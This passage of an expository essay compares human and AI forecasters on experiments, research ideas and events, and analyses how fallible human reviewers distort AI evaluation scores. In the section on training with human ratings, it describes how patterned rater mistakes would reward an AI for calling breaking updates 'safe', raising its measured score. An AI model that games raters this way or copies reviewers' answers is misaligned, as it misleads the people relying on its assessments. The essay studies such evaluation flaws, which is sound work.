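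The project also put the most accurate 2% of forecasters from the first year, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, compared the groups' Brier scores, on which 0 is perfect, for forecasts made 30 days before each question closed:

| Comparison | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|
| Training, for people working alone | 0.21 | 0.19 |
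| Training, for people in teams | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Teamwork, for untrained people | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Teamwork, for trained people | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Superforecaster teams instead of ordinary trained teams | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The scores differ between rows partly because the groups answered different sets of questions.

In the second year, superforecasters' predictions from the first week of a question were about as accurate as those that untrained people working alone made in its last week. If the superforecasters had merely been lucky in the first year, their results should have fallen back towards the average. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) found no such fall in either of the next two years. But the project chose them for their accuracy and then let them work together, so part of their advantage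 probably came from having good teammates.

Satopää and colleagues also divided the forecasters' errors into bias, missing information and noise. Noise is random variation unrelated to the outcome, such as a reaction to an irrelevant news story. They estimate that removing all the noise would have cut the Brier scores by about half, while either removing the bias or supplying the missing information would have cut them by about a quarter. Even the training, which warned people about biases, worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

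All of these gains are for forecasts of events. Training and teamwork may well help with forecasts of effects, but the tournaments did not test this.

Some direct evidence supports choosing forecasters by their track record. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment on incentives, accuracy on one treatment helped predict accuracy on the others, strongly among non-experts but only weakly among academics. An organisation that wants to pick its best forecasters would therefore need to score them on many changes, especially if they all know the subject well.

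### What averaging can remove

Averaging several people's forecasts is easy and has the best direct evidence of any method for improving forecasts of effects. It cut the academics' average error from 8% to 5% in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, and improved accuracy by a smaller amount in GoodUI's study of A/B tests.

Averaging works because people's separate errors partly cancel. If one forecaster is 6 points too high and another is 4 too low, their average is only 1 too high. When errors are independent, averaging n forecasts divides the standard deviation of the error by the square root of n. If four raters' errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 5. In the earlier example, this would raise the weight on the rating from 0.2 to 25 / (25 + 25), or 0.5. An idea that the four rated 10 points above average would then be expected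 to be 5 points above average instead of 2. The team would also choose better, so the top-rated idea out of 100 would be about 8.9 points above average instead of 5.6.

Averaging forecasts does not cancel errors that everyone shares. If every forecaster is 4 points too high, the average is too, however many people take part. Suppose the raters' error of 10 points has a shared part with a standard deviation of 8 and a part specific to each rater with a standard deviation of 6. Their squares, 64 and 36, add up to 100, the square of the total error. Averaging four raters reduces the 36 to 9 but leaves the shared 64 unchanged, so the error of the average only falls to about 8.5. With a thousand raters it would still be about 8.

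Forecasters can share an error because they have read the same exaggerated study, or because none of them knows about a hidden dependency. The survey's design can also cause a shared error. DellaVigna and colleagues found that a slider with a wider range raised low and high forecasts alike, so averaging the forecasts would not have removed the increase.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) measured how averaging forecasts affected bias, information and noise in the Good Judgment data. Averaging the forecasts of untrained people working alone improved the Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise. It also worsened the score by about 0.02 by adding bias and losing information, for a net gain of about 0.05. Increasing the group size from 5 to 75 brought little further improvement.

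Averaging probability forecasts can add bias because probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%. If the right forecast is 95%, a forecaster can be 40 points too low but at most 5 points too high, so the average tends to be too close to 50%.

Averaging forecasts can also lose information when people know different things. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each then learns a different, independent piece of evidence that raises their forecast to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew both pieces should say about 84%. A team has to ask people for their reasons as well as their numbers to find out whether a disagreement reflects noise or different knowledge.

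## How do AI systems compare with people at the same forecasts?

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to predict the results of 70 survey experiments. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects. When people forecast results from the same experiments, they did about as well as GPT-4. In Evans and colleagues' collection of 104 papers, the average human forecasts had a correlation of 0.28, probably because the experiments in those papers were harder to predict.

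Researchers who want a fair comparison have to give people and AI systems the same questions. They also have to rule out leakage, which occurs when a model's training data contains the answers. Even then, the result applies only to the models they tested, and newer ones may do much better.

### Survey experiments

Hewitt and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to answer the surveys as a representative sample of Americans would, then compared its simulated answers across the versions of each survey, instead of asking it how large each effect would be. For example, to predict whether a message about pollution raises support for a fuel tax, they would collect simulated answers with and without the message and take the difference.

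The final version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 469 effects and about 119,000 participants. GPT-4's accuracy was similar to that of pooled human forecasts. The correlation was also high for studies that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, so leakage cannot explain the result. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, as people usually do, so it was better at ranking messages than at predicting how much difference each would make.

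Averaging people's forecasts usually makes them more accurate, so a pooled forecast is harder to match than one person's. GPT-4 was therefore probably more accurate than most of the individual people in the comparison, which matters to a team that would otherwise ask one colleague.

Hewitt and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large experiments that try many treatments at once. The correlations were lower for these 606 effects, but GPT-4 still did about as well as pooled expert forecasts, so the megastudies seem to have been hard for both to predict.

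Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, which compared forecasts from 119 experts and two models for a single experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The experts' combined forecasts had a correlation of 0.87 with the results, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4 and only 0.07 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. In a second study, university students made more accurate forecasts when they could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4.

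Vivalt tested much newer models on economics experiments, but compared them with simple rules instead of people. On the 862 questions from the most recent papers, the mean squared error fell from 0.030 for GPT-5.1 (2025) to 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra (2026). Five of the six models also estimated their uncertainty well. Their 80% ranges contained the result 75–83% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-5.1.

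Leakage was a risk in this study. The models recognised some results from papers whose findings had already appeared elsewhere, so Vivalt excluded those papers. She also tested the models after removing up to half of the remaining papers, starting with those each model had predicted best. The models still beat a forecast based on the average effect in the other papers. GPT-4 already matched pooled human forecasts on survey experiments, so the best models of 2026 may well be ahead of people, but we cannot confirm this from Vivalt's study.

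### Which research idea will work better?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared people with an AI system at predicting which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of standard tests. The ideas, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, came from conference papers that reported results for both. Forecasters only had to pick the better idea, not predict how much better it would do.

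The AI system was a version of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, that Wen and colleagues had trained further on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas. It could also search for related papers. It was right on 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs. The 25 human experts judged only 45 of these pairs, with five experts judging each one. All 45 were about language processing, and Wen and colleagues describe them as a challenging subset.

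| Forecaster | Correct answers out of 45 |
|---|---|
| AI system | 29 (64.4%) |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 (60.0%) |
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 (48.9%) |

The figure for the best experts overstates their skill, because Wen and colleagues chose them by their scores on these same pairs. Some of them may just have been lucky.

The majority vote did no better than a coin toss. On average, an expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it, so the experts had few opinions in common. Dooskin's A/B testing practitioners often agreed with one another but were still no better than chance.

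A lead of seven pairs over the majority vote is also weak evidence that the system is better than experts. If the two were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, a gap this large would occur about 15% of the time. The system's score on the full test set leaves little doubt that it has skill, but no people attempted the other 1,540 pairs, so there is no human score to compare it with on those.

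To guard against leakage, Wen and colleagues made sure every test pair included at least one idea published after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends, and let the system retrieve only papers from before that date. They also tested it on 33 pairs of unpublished ideas, which other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each putting into practice. The system got 21 of these right (63.6%), which is encouraging, but 33 pairs are too few to rule out luck.

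A system could also score well without assessing the ideas, by always choosing the newer one, because papers usually report that their new method beats older ones. Wen and colleagues therefore checked the pairs in which the older idea had won and found that the system was about as accurate on those. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas did not make the system more likely to choose them.

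They then used a language model to suggest hundreds of other superficial cues and tested 289 of them. The system was right 81% of the time on average when a cue pointed to the winning idea, and 69% when the cue pointed to the losing one. It may have relied on some of these cues, but it could usually find the winner without them. Mathematical complexity hardly affected the system but often misled the human experts, who preferred mathematically complex ideas that turned out not to work.

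Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time. Wen and colleagues treat this as no better than guessing, but it may reflect some skill. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and gave credit only if both answers were correct, so a model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25%.

A May 2026 follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan), suggests that training on past results can matter more than model size. A small model with 8 billion parameters, trained on more than 10,000 pairs of ideas, picked the winning idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a leading general-purpose model from 2025.

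Mule and colleagues did not test people, and their main test was easier in two ways. They left out pairs with nearly equal scores. They also drew the training and test ideas from the same years, so the small model could have learned in training which techniques would later succeed. They report that the model's skill carried over to newer ideas from other fields and to Wen and colleagues' pairs.

The gap between models and people was larger in neuroscience. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested both on the same findings by having them tell the summary of a real paper from a copy with altered results. The news site The Decoder reports that the models were right 81.4% of the time and the experts 63.4%. Wen and colleagues consider this task much easier than their own, because even a small model can exceed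 80% after some training. The rest of the summary may also contain clues to the result, and someone forecasting a new change has no such summary to read.

### Forecasts of events

AI systems have also caught up with some of the best human forecasters of events. The best-known evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which AI systems forecast future events. Half of its questions are about data series such as share prices. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and include whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup.

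In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could not statistically distinguish the leading AI system's overall accuracy from that of superforecasters. It said the results fit parity better than an AI lead. The system, which the company Cassi AI submitted that May, combined several models with searches for current information. On the market questions, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

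Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this comparison. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are serious. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered the questions once, working mostly alone. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their forecasts, and teamwork improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's experiments.

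The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so they also answered different questions from the latest AI systems. ForecastBench compares the two groups by adjusting statistically for how hard each question was. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy other people's forecasts. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for each market question, which is in effect a crowd's estimate of the probability. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, a 2025 model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

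The superforecasters had the prices too, as Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out. Dominus worked out what score a forecaster would get by submitting the given price unchanged, on a scale where higher is better:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
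| Copying the given price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Cassi AI's system could not have achieved its score by copying either the price it was given or the more recent price from the day the forecasts were due, which would have scored about 72.3. But most AI systems would have done better by copying the price. Of the 527 sets of forecasts that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was demonstrably more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest.

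Metaculus, a forecasting website, makes a cleaner comparison. In its tournaments, ten professional forecasters and a large number of bots (programs built around AI models) answer the same new questions. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines the professionals' answers into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another, choosing the bots by their results on separate questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where 0 is a tie and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

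| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance, though this does not prove that the teams are equally good. In the spring tournament, which had 99 shared questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so either team could have been slightly better. But the interval excludes a gap close to the size of the one in 2025. Good Judgment's claim that the professionals have led every tournament by a large margin therefore does not hold for 2026.

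The two teams reached similar scores. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The best individual forecasters were still human in the summer, when four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

The benefit of averaging depends on how skilled the forecasters are, as well as how many there are. Adding more bots to the team lowered its score. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1, because many of them were much weaker than the top ten.

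In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, he considered them close to top human performance (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). At the time, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition open to both people and bots. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems.

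### Errors that people and models share

Two equally accurate forecasters can make different mistakes, and then each can catch some of the other's. If they make the same mistakes, their agreement is misleading. Suppose a school programme will raise test scores by 0.05 SD. An AI system predicts 0.16 SD, and an expert who checks the forecast expects 0.15 SD. The expert will probably approve the forecast, although it is more than three times the true effect, and might have questioned a correct forecast of 0.05 SD.

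This danger is realistic, because both GPT-4 and human forecasters overestimated the effects of social science experiments, possibly because models learn from human writing, including published studies with exaggerated results. Dooskin suspected something similar of Gemini's predictions of A/B tests.

AI systems and people don't make all the same errors. Mathematical complexity misled Wen and colleagues' system much less easily than it misled the human experts. Students in Lippert and colleagues' study made better forecasts when they consulted GPT-4, which suggests that it added something they lacked.

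Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models from 2026 to predict how 269 changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimated how much the scores changed. If so, their error was the opposite of GPT-4's in social science, where it overestimated effects.

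That conclusion depends on how they fitted the line. They plotted forecasts against results and found that, for Opus 5.5, every extra 10 units of actual change came with only 6.1 extra units of forecast change, a slope of 0.61. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have a slope below 1 if it has incomplete information, because it should then make cautious forecasts.

Someone who has a forecast and wants to know what will happen needs the slope of results against forecasts, as in Vivalt's study. The two slopes multiply to give the square of the correlation, which was 0.49 for Opus 5.5:

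slope of results against forecasts = 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

For every extra 10 units of change that Opus 5.5 forecast, the actual change was about 8 units larger, a slope of about 0.8. By this measure, Opus 5.5 exaggerated the differences between changes. The other four models exaggerated them more, with slopes of about 0.6 to 0.7. Bansal and colleagues did not ask people to make the same forecasts, so we don't know whether experts would have exaggerated in the same way.

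### From events to effects

An AI system that forecasts events as well as a superforecaster may still be poor at forecasting the effects of a change. One Metaculus question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Suppose Tesla cuts its prices and delivers 400,000 vehicles, 10,000 of them because of the cut. A forecaster who thought the cut would have no effect could still predict 396,000 deliveries and be only 1% off. Even a conditional forecast of deliveries if Tesla cuts prices doesn't give the effect, which is the difference between deliveries with the cut and deliveries without it.

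Event forecasters can also often start from a good estimate, such as a market price. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd considered the answer nearly settled. People forecasting what a software update will break or how much a new rule will cost rarely have a market price to start from. Without one, ForecastBench's basic models did little better on market questions than they would have by always answering 50%. The best systems of 2026, which can search for information, would presumably do much better.

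The studies of survey experiments and research ideas are closer to impact assessment because they test forecasts of what a treatment or technique will do. But the researchers again specified the outcomes in advance, so these comparisons do not show whether people or AI systems are better at noticing effects that nobody has listed.

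## What happens when fallible human judgement is used as the ground truth?

Before a team makes a technical change, it has no results against which to check an AI's assessment of the change's likely effects. The team usually asks an experienced colleague whether the assessment looks right. The colleague's opinion becomes the ground truth, so any mistake in it distorts the AI's score.

### How a fallible reviewer marks a better forecaster

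Suppose an AI system and a human reviewer each say whether each of many software updates will break something. The AI is right with probability a, and the human with probability h. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the two agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the updates that the human gets wrong, and

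agreement = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

The table uses h = 0.6, which is about how often visitors to GuessTheTest picked the winning version of a web page.

| AI's true accuracy | Score when marked against the human |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60% |
| 90% | 58% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% |

Suppose a reviewer who is right 60% of the time grades an AI's yes-or-no forecasts. A perfect AI scores only 60%, because it disagrees with the reviewer every time the reviewer is wrong. If the AI's errors are independent of the reviewer's, an AI that is right 90% of the time scores just 6 points more than one that is right 60% of the time.

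The more accurate AI still scores higher on average, as long as the reviewer is right more than half the time. A reviewer who is right exactly half the time gives every AI an average score of 50%. Dooskin's A/B testing practitioners were close to this, picking the winner 48.5% of the time.

If the AI is right 90% of the time, it and the reviewer will disagree on about 42 updates in 100, and the AI will be right on 36 of those. A reviewer who always overrules the AI will therefore be wrong in six out of seven disagreements.

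Someone who knows the reviewer's accuracy can rearrange the formula to recover the AI's:

a = (agreement + h − 1) / (2h − 1)

With 58% agreement and h = 0.6, this gives 0.18 / 0.2, or 90%. But dividing by 0.2 also multiplies the sampling error by five. In a test on 100 updates, the agreement rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the standard error of the AI's estimated accuracy is about 25 points. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so the team needs 25 times as many updates, or 2,500, to reduce it to 5 points. With a perfect answer key, 36 would be enough. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the correction multiplies the error by only 1.25.

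The result also depends heavily on h, which few teams know precisely. If the reviewer is really right 65% of the time, 58% agreement implies that the AI is right 77% of the time instead of 90%. If the reviewer is right 55% of the time, the formula gives an impossible 130%.

### Mistakes that the AI and the reviewer share

The correction fails if the AI tends to make the same mistakes as the reviewer. An AI that always gives the reviewer's answer scores 100% but is right only 60% of the time. The formula would put its accuracy at 300%, which is impossible, so the error would at least be noticeable.

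Milder copying is harder to detect. Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time, gives the reviewer's answer on one update in eight, and judges the rest independently. It will agree with the reviewer 58% of the time. An independent AI that is right 90% of the time would agree just as often, so the correction would estimate 90% accuracy for both.

An AI can share a reviewer's mistakes without seeing the reviewer's answers, for example because both have learned from the same exaggerated studies. The same problem arises in medicine. *Evaluation of the accuracy of diagnostic scales for a syndrome* discusses diagnostic questionnaires in Chinese medicine, which researchers have checked against practitioners' opinions. A questionnaire looks less accurate than it is when the practitioners' mistakes are independent of its own, but mistakes they share with it can bias its measured accuracy in either direction.

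Shared mistakes matter even more if developers use human ratings to train the AI. In one common method, they reward the AI for answers that raters approve. What the AI learns then depends on whether the raters' mistakes follow a pattern.

If raters are wrong at random on 40% of updates, they still reward the true answer 60% of the time and the false one 40%. Telling the truth remains the best strategy, and with enough examples the mistakes average out.

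Suppose raters usually overlook one kind of problem, calling an update safe 70% of the time when it changes only a default setting but breaks another program. An AI that correctly predicts the breakage earns the reward 30% of the time, while one that says "safe" earns it 70% of the time. Training will teach the AI to call these updates safe, and its measured score will rise. The team will then lose the AI's help on the updates where its reviewers most need it.

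Many human errors follow patterns. Forecasters of experiments tended to overestimate effects, and the programmers in Tóth's study missed most of the links between pieces of code. More ratings from the same kinds of people would reinforce errors like these.

### Marking a long list against a short one

Errors in human judgement distort the scores for lists of effects more than those for yes-or-no answers, because a reviewer may treat every effect missing from their own list as a false alarm. Suppose a change has 60 effects. A human reviewer lists 20, of which 18 are real. An AI lists 54, all real, but only 16 of them are also on the human's list. The reviewer may then count the other 38 as false alarms.

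| | Marked against the human's list | Marked against the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| AI's precision | 16 of 54 (30%) | 54 of 54 (100%) |
| AI's recall | 16 of 20 (80%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |

The AI found 38 real effects that the human missed, but these are counted as false alarms. It also loses credit for leaving out the human's two mistakes.

If the AI dropped those 38 effects, its measured precision would rise from 30% to 100% and its measured recall would stay at 80%, but its true recall would fall from 90% to 27%. Developers who trained or chose an AI by the measured scores would therefore favour one that finds less than a third of the effects.

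Peer review of scientific papers shows how often this could happen. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some reviews came from the journals' own reviewers and others from three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro). Forty-five scientists in matching fields then spent 469 hours judging the 2,960 criticisms in these reviews.

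About 26% of the AI models' criticisms matched nothing the human reviewers had written. An evaluation that used the human reviews as its answer key would have counted all of these as errors. The scientists judged 82% of them correct, compared with 84% of the criticisms that did match a human's.

On average, one human reviewer raised only 26% of the criticisms that another had raised about the same paper. An AI reviewer raised 27%, so its recall was low but about the same as a second expert's.

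Agreement among AI systems cannot replace a good answer key. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for pairs of humans, so a list built from several models' reviews would be less varied than its length suggests. The models also made mistakes that the human reviewers did not, such as misunderstanding a subfield's conventions.

### Code that maintainers had already accepted

Reviewers can also disagree with earlier decisions on the same work. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) from AI models and 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know which were which, and they accepted only 68% of the human patches.

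Some of these rejections may have been justified, because a project's standards can change. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use. Still, they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over minor problems.

Scientific committees can be just as inconsistent. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same submissions, about a tenth of the total. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

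METR allowed for the maintainers' strictness by dividing each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%. In its example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. If we read this score as the share of the model's patches that are good, the calculation assumes that maintainers never accept a bad one. Without that assumption,

share accepted = 0.68 × share good + f × (1 − share good)

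where f is the share of bad patches that maintainers accept. If f is 0, half of the model's patches are good. If f is 10%, the share of good patches is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%.

METR has a little evidence about f. In a side check, maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the projects' automatic tests. These patches covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one. If f were about 4%, the share of good patches would be 47%, close to METR's figure. However, METR did not choose these patches at random, and bad patches that pass the tests are probably harder to recognise than those that fail.

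The 68% is uncertain too, because it comes from only 47 patches. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score of 50% could be anywhere from 42% to 62% for this reason alone. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty.

METR's main conclusion holds despite these objections. The models' adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the share of their patches that passed the automatic tests. Correcting for bad patches that maintainers accepted would widen this gap.

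### When the answer key is wrong

Experts make mistakes even in calculations with a definite answer. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from physicists who had already worked out the answers. The problems covered fields from fluid flow to black holes, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several of the problems wrong. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the physicists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in every case the corrected solution agreed with the model's. The model's final score was 49 out of 50, but it would have been lower if no one had rechecked the physicists' solutions.

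As an AI improves, mistakes in the answer key make up a larger share of its apparent errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and its mistakes are independent of the AI's. An AI that is right 80% of the time will have about 230 answers marked wrong, of which 40 are actually correct. An AI that is right 99% of the time will have about 59 marked wrong, of which nearly 50 are correct, so anyone studying those answers to learn where the AI fails would mostly be studying mistakes in the key.

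When researchers build a test from questions that earlier models failed, they collect questions with wrong reference answers as well as hard ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that, in image sets for testing computer vision, selecting the images that models got wrong raises the share with wrong labels.

Rechecking the answers that an AI seems to have got wrong is useful, but rechecking only those can overstate its accuracy. Suppose the AI and the reviewer are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 answers, they will agree on 52, including 16 on which both are wrong. If an infallible expert settles the other 48, the AI will be right on 24 of them. Counting all 52 agreements as correct then gives the AI a score of 76%, although its true accuracy is 60%. An AI that copied all of the reviewer's answers would score 100%, because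 none of its answers would be rechecked.

In *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical tests, advises against rechecking only the cases on which two tests disagree. Rechecking those cases can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. To estimate accuracy without bias, researchers also have to recheck some of the cases on which the tests agree.

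The danger is smaller in physics than in yes-or-no forecasts. Chandra and colleagues required hard-to-guess numerical answers, so a physicist and a model making separate mistakes would rarely reach the same number. They could still share a mistake if both relied on the same faulty formula. Some of the physicists had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

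### Older statistics for imperfect tests

Medical researchers have long had to judge new tests against older ones that make mistakes. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) point out that when researchers treat a physician's diagnosis as correct, a computer's diagnoses appear to contain more errors than they actually do. Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right, because this biases the estimated error rates of everyone else.

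Rogan and Gladen published the best-known correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They wanted to know what share of a population had a disease, given the share that tested positive. Their formula uses the test's sensitivity, which is the share of ill people who test positive, and its specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative:

true share = (share positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

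The correction for yes-or-no forecasts is a special case of this formula, with a correct AI answer in place of the illness and the reviewer's verdict in place of the test. If the reviewer is right with probability h, sensitivity and specificity both equal h. METR's adjustment is another special case, with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 100%.

Reviewers may be better at recognising good work than at catching bad work. Suppose they approve 95% of good impact assessments but also half of the bad ones. If 60% of an AI's assessments are good, reviewers will approve 77% of all its assessments, so the AI will look better than it is. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the general formula for this bias when people mark a model's answers.

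Rogan and Gladen's correction requires knowing how often the test or reviewer is wrong, which researchers usually have to estimate from a small sample. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* applies the correction to a study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of this uncertainty arises because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

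The error rates used to correct judgements also have to apply to the new cases. A reviewer who is right about 90% of small bug fixes may be right about a much smaller share of large redesigns. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, AI models judged whether image labels were wrong. The corrected estimates ranged from 42% to 87%, depending on which set of images was used to measure the models' error rates.

Researchers now use the same correction when one AI system marks another's answers, as in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They estimate the AI judge's error rates on a sample of answers with known labels. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), these labels come from people, so the correction removes the AI judge's errors but not any in the human labels.

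Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests when neither test's rates are known beforehand. Researchers give both tests to everyone in two populations, one of which has a higher rate of the disease. In each population, they record the share of people who test positive on both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither. These four shares must add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent figures, and the two together supply six. There are also six unknowns: a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each test, and the share of people with the disease in each population.

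They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. An earlier study had found 3.0% and 3.3% in patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, so the method worked well here.

A software company could apply this method to minor updates and major releases. It would ask an AI and a human reviewer to predict which changes in each group will break something, and count how often they agree. But the method assumes that each forecaster is as accurate on major releases as on minor updates, which is doubtful because major releases are harder to assess. It also assumes that the forecasters' mistakes are independent. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less plausible for an AI and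 a human reviewer, because the AI learned about software from human writing.

The same data also fit a second solution, in which the ill and the healthy swap places and every test's correct and incorrect results are reversed. To rule out the second solution, researchers have to assume that at least one of the tests does better than chance. That assumption is easy to accept for an established medical test, but less so for forecasts of A/B tests.

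A team with several reviewers can estimate the correct answers and each reviewer's error rate using the method in Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. The method starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority's. It then estimates how often each reviewer departs from these answers, gives more weight to the reviewers who seem reliable, and updates the answers. It repeats the estimation and updating until the results stop changing.

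This method helps when one careful reviewer works alongside several careless ones whose mistakes are unrelated. It can fail when reviewers share a false belief, because it then rates those who hold the belief as reliable. For example, it could have rated Dooskin's practitioners as accurate because they agreed with each other.

In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) note that the method also ignores that some questions are harder than others, and they add each question's difficulty to the model. More elaborate models still rest on assumptions that are hard to test. The FDA notes that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different error rates, and recommends reporting the results of several.

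### When human judgement is a sound standard

People judge the results of a technical change much better after it happens than before. Once an update is out, anyone can see whether a program that used to start now crashes. A reviewer who could not have predicted the crash can still record it correctly and use that record to grade an AI's earlier prediction. If the prediction was about the update's effect, the reviewer also needs to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the update.

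The question people are asked to judge also has to be clear. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people labelled the outcomes of past research questions in astronomy, and their agreement was only 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two leading AI models agreed with each other at 0.60, but their labels could still be wrong. The paper proposes using fewer categories, with conditions that people can check, and measuring how well people agree before scoring any AI system against their labels.

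A reviewer can also check some claims before a change is made. For example, a reviewer can check an AI's claim that the refund page uses a function a programmer plans to delete by looking at the code. Checking a claim is easier than producing a complete list from memory, as Tóth's programmers showed when they accepted many links they had earlier missed. In the example with 60 effects, a reviewer who checked each of the AI's 54 items would measure its precision as 100% instead of 30%, but would not find the six effects the AI missed.

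Kim and colleagues used this approach when they asked scientists to judge each criticism against the paper. Two scientists separately judged 908 of the criticisms and agreed 86% of the time about whether a criticism was correct. But most of the criticisms were correct, so two people who approved criticisms at random, at the same high rates, would have agreed about 80% of the time. The scientists' verdicts are a better standard than a comparison of lists, but they may be less reliable for identifying the criticisms that were wrong.

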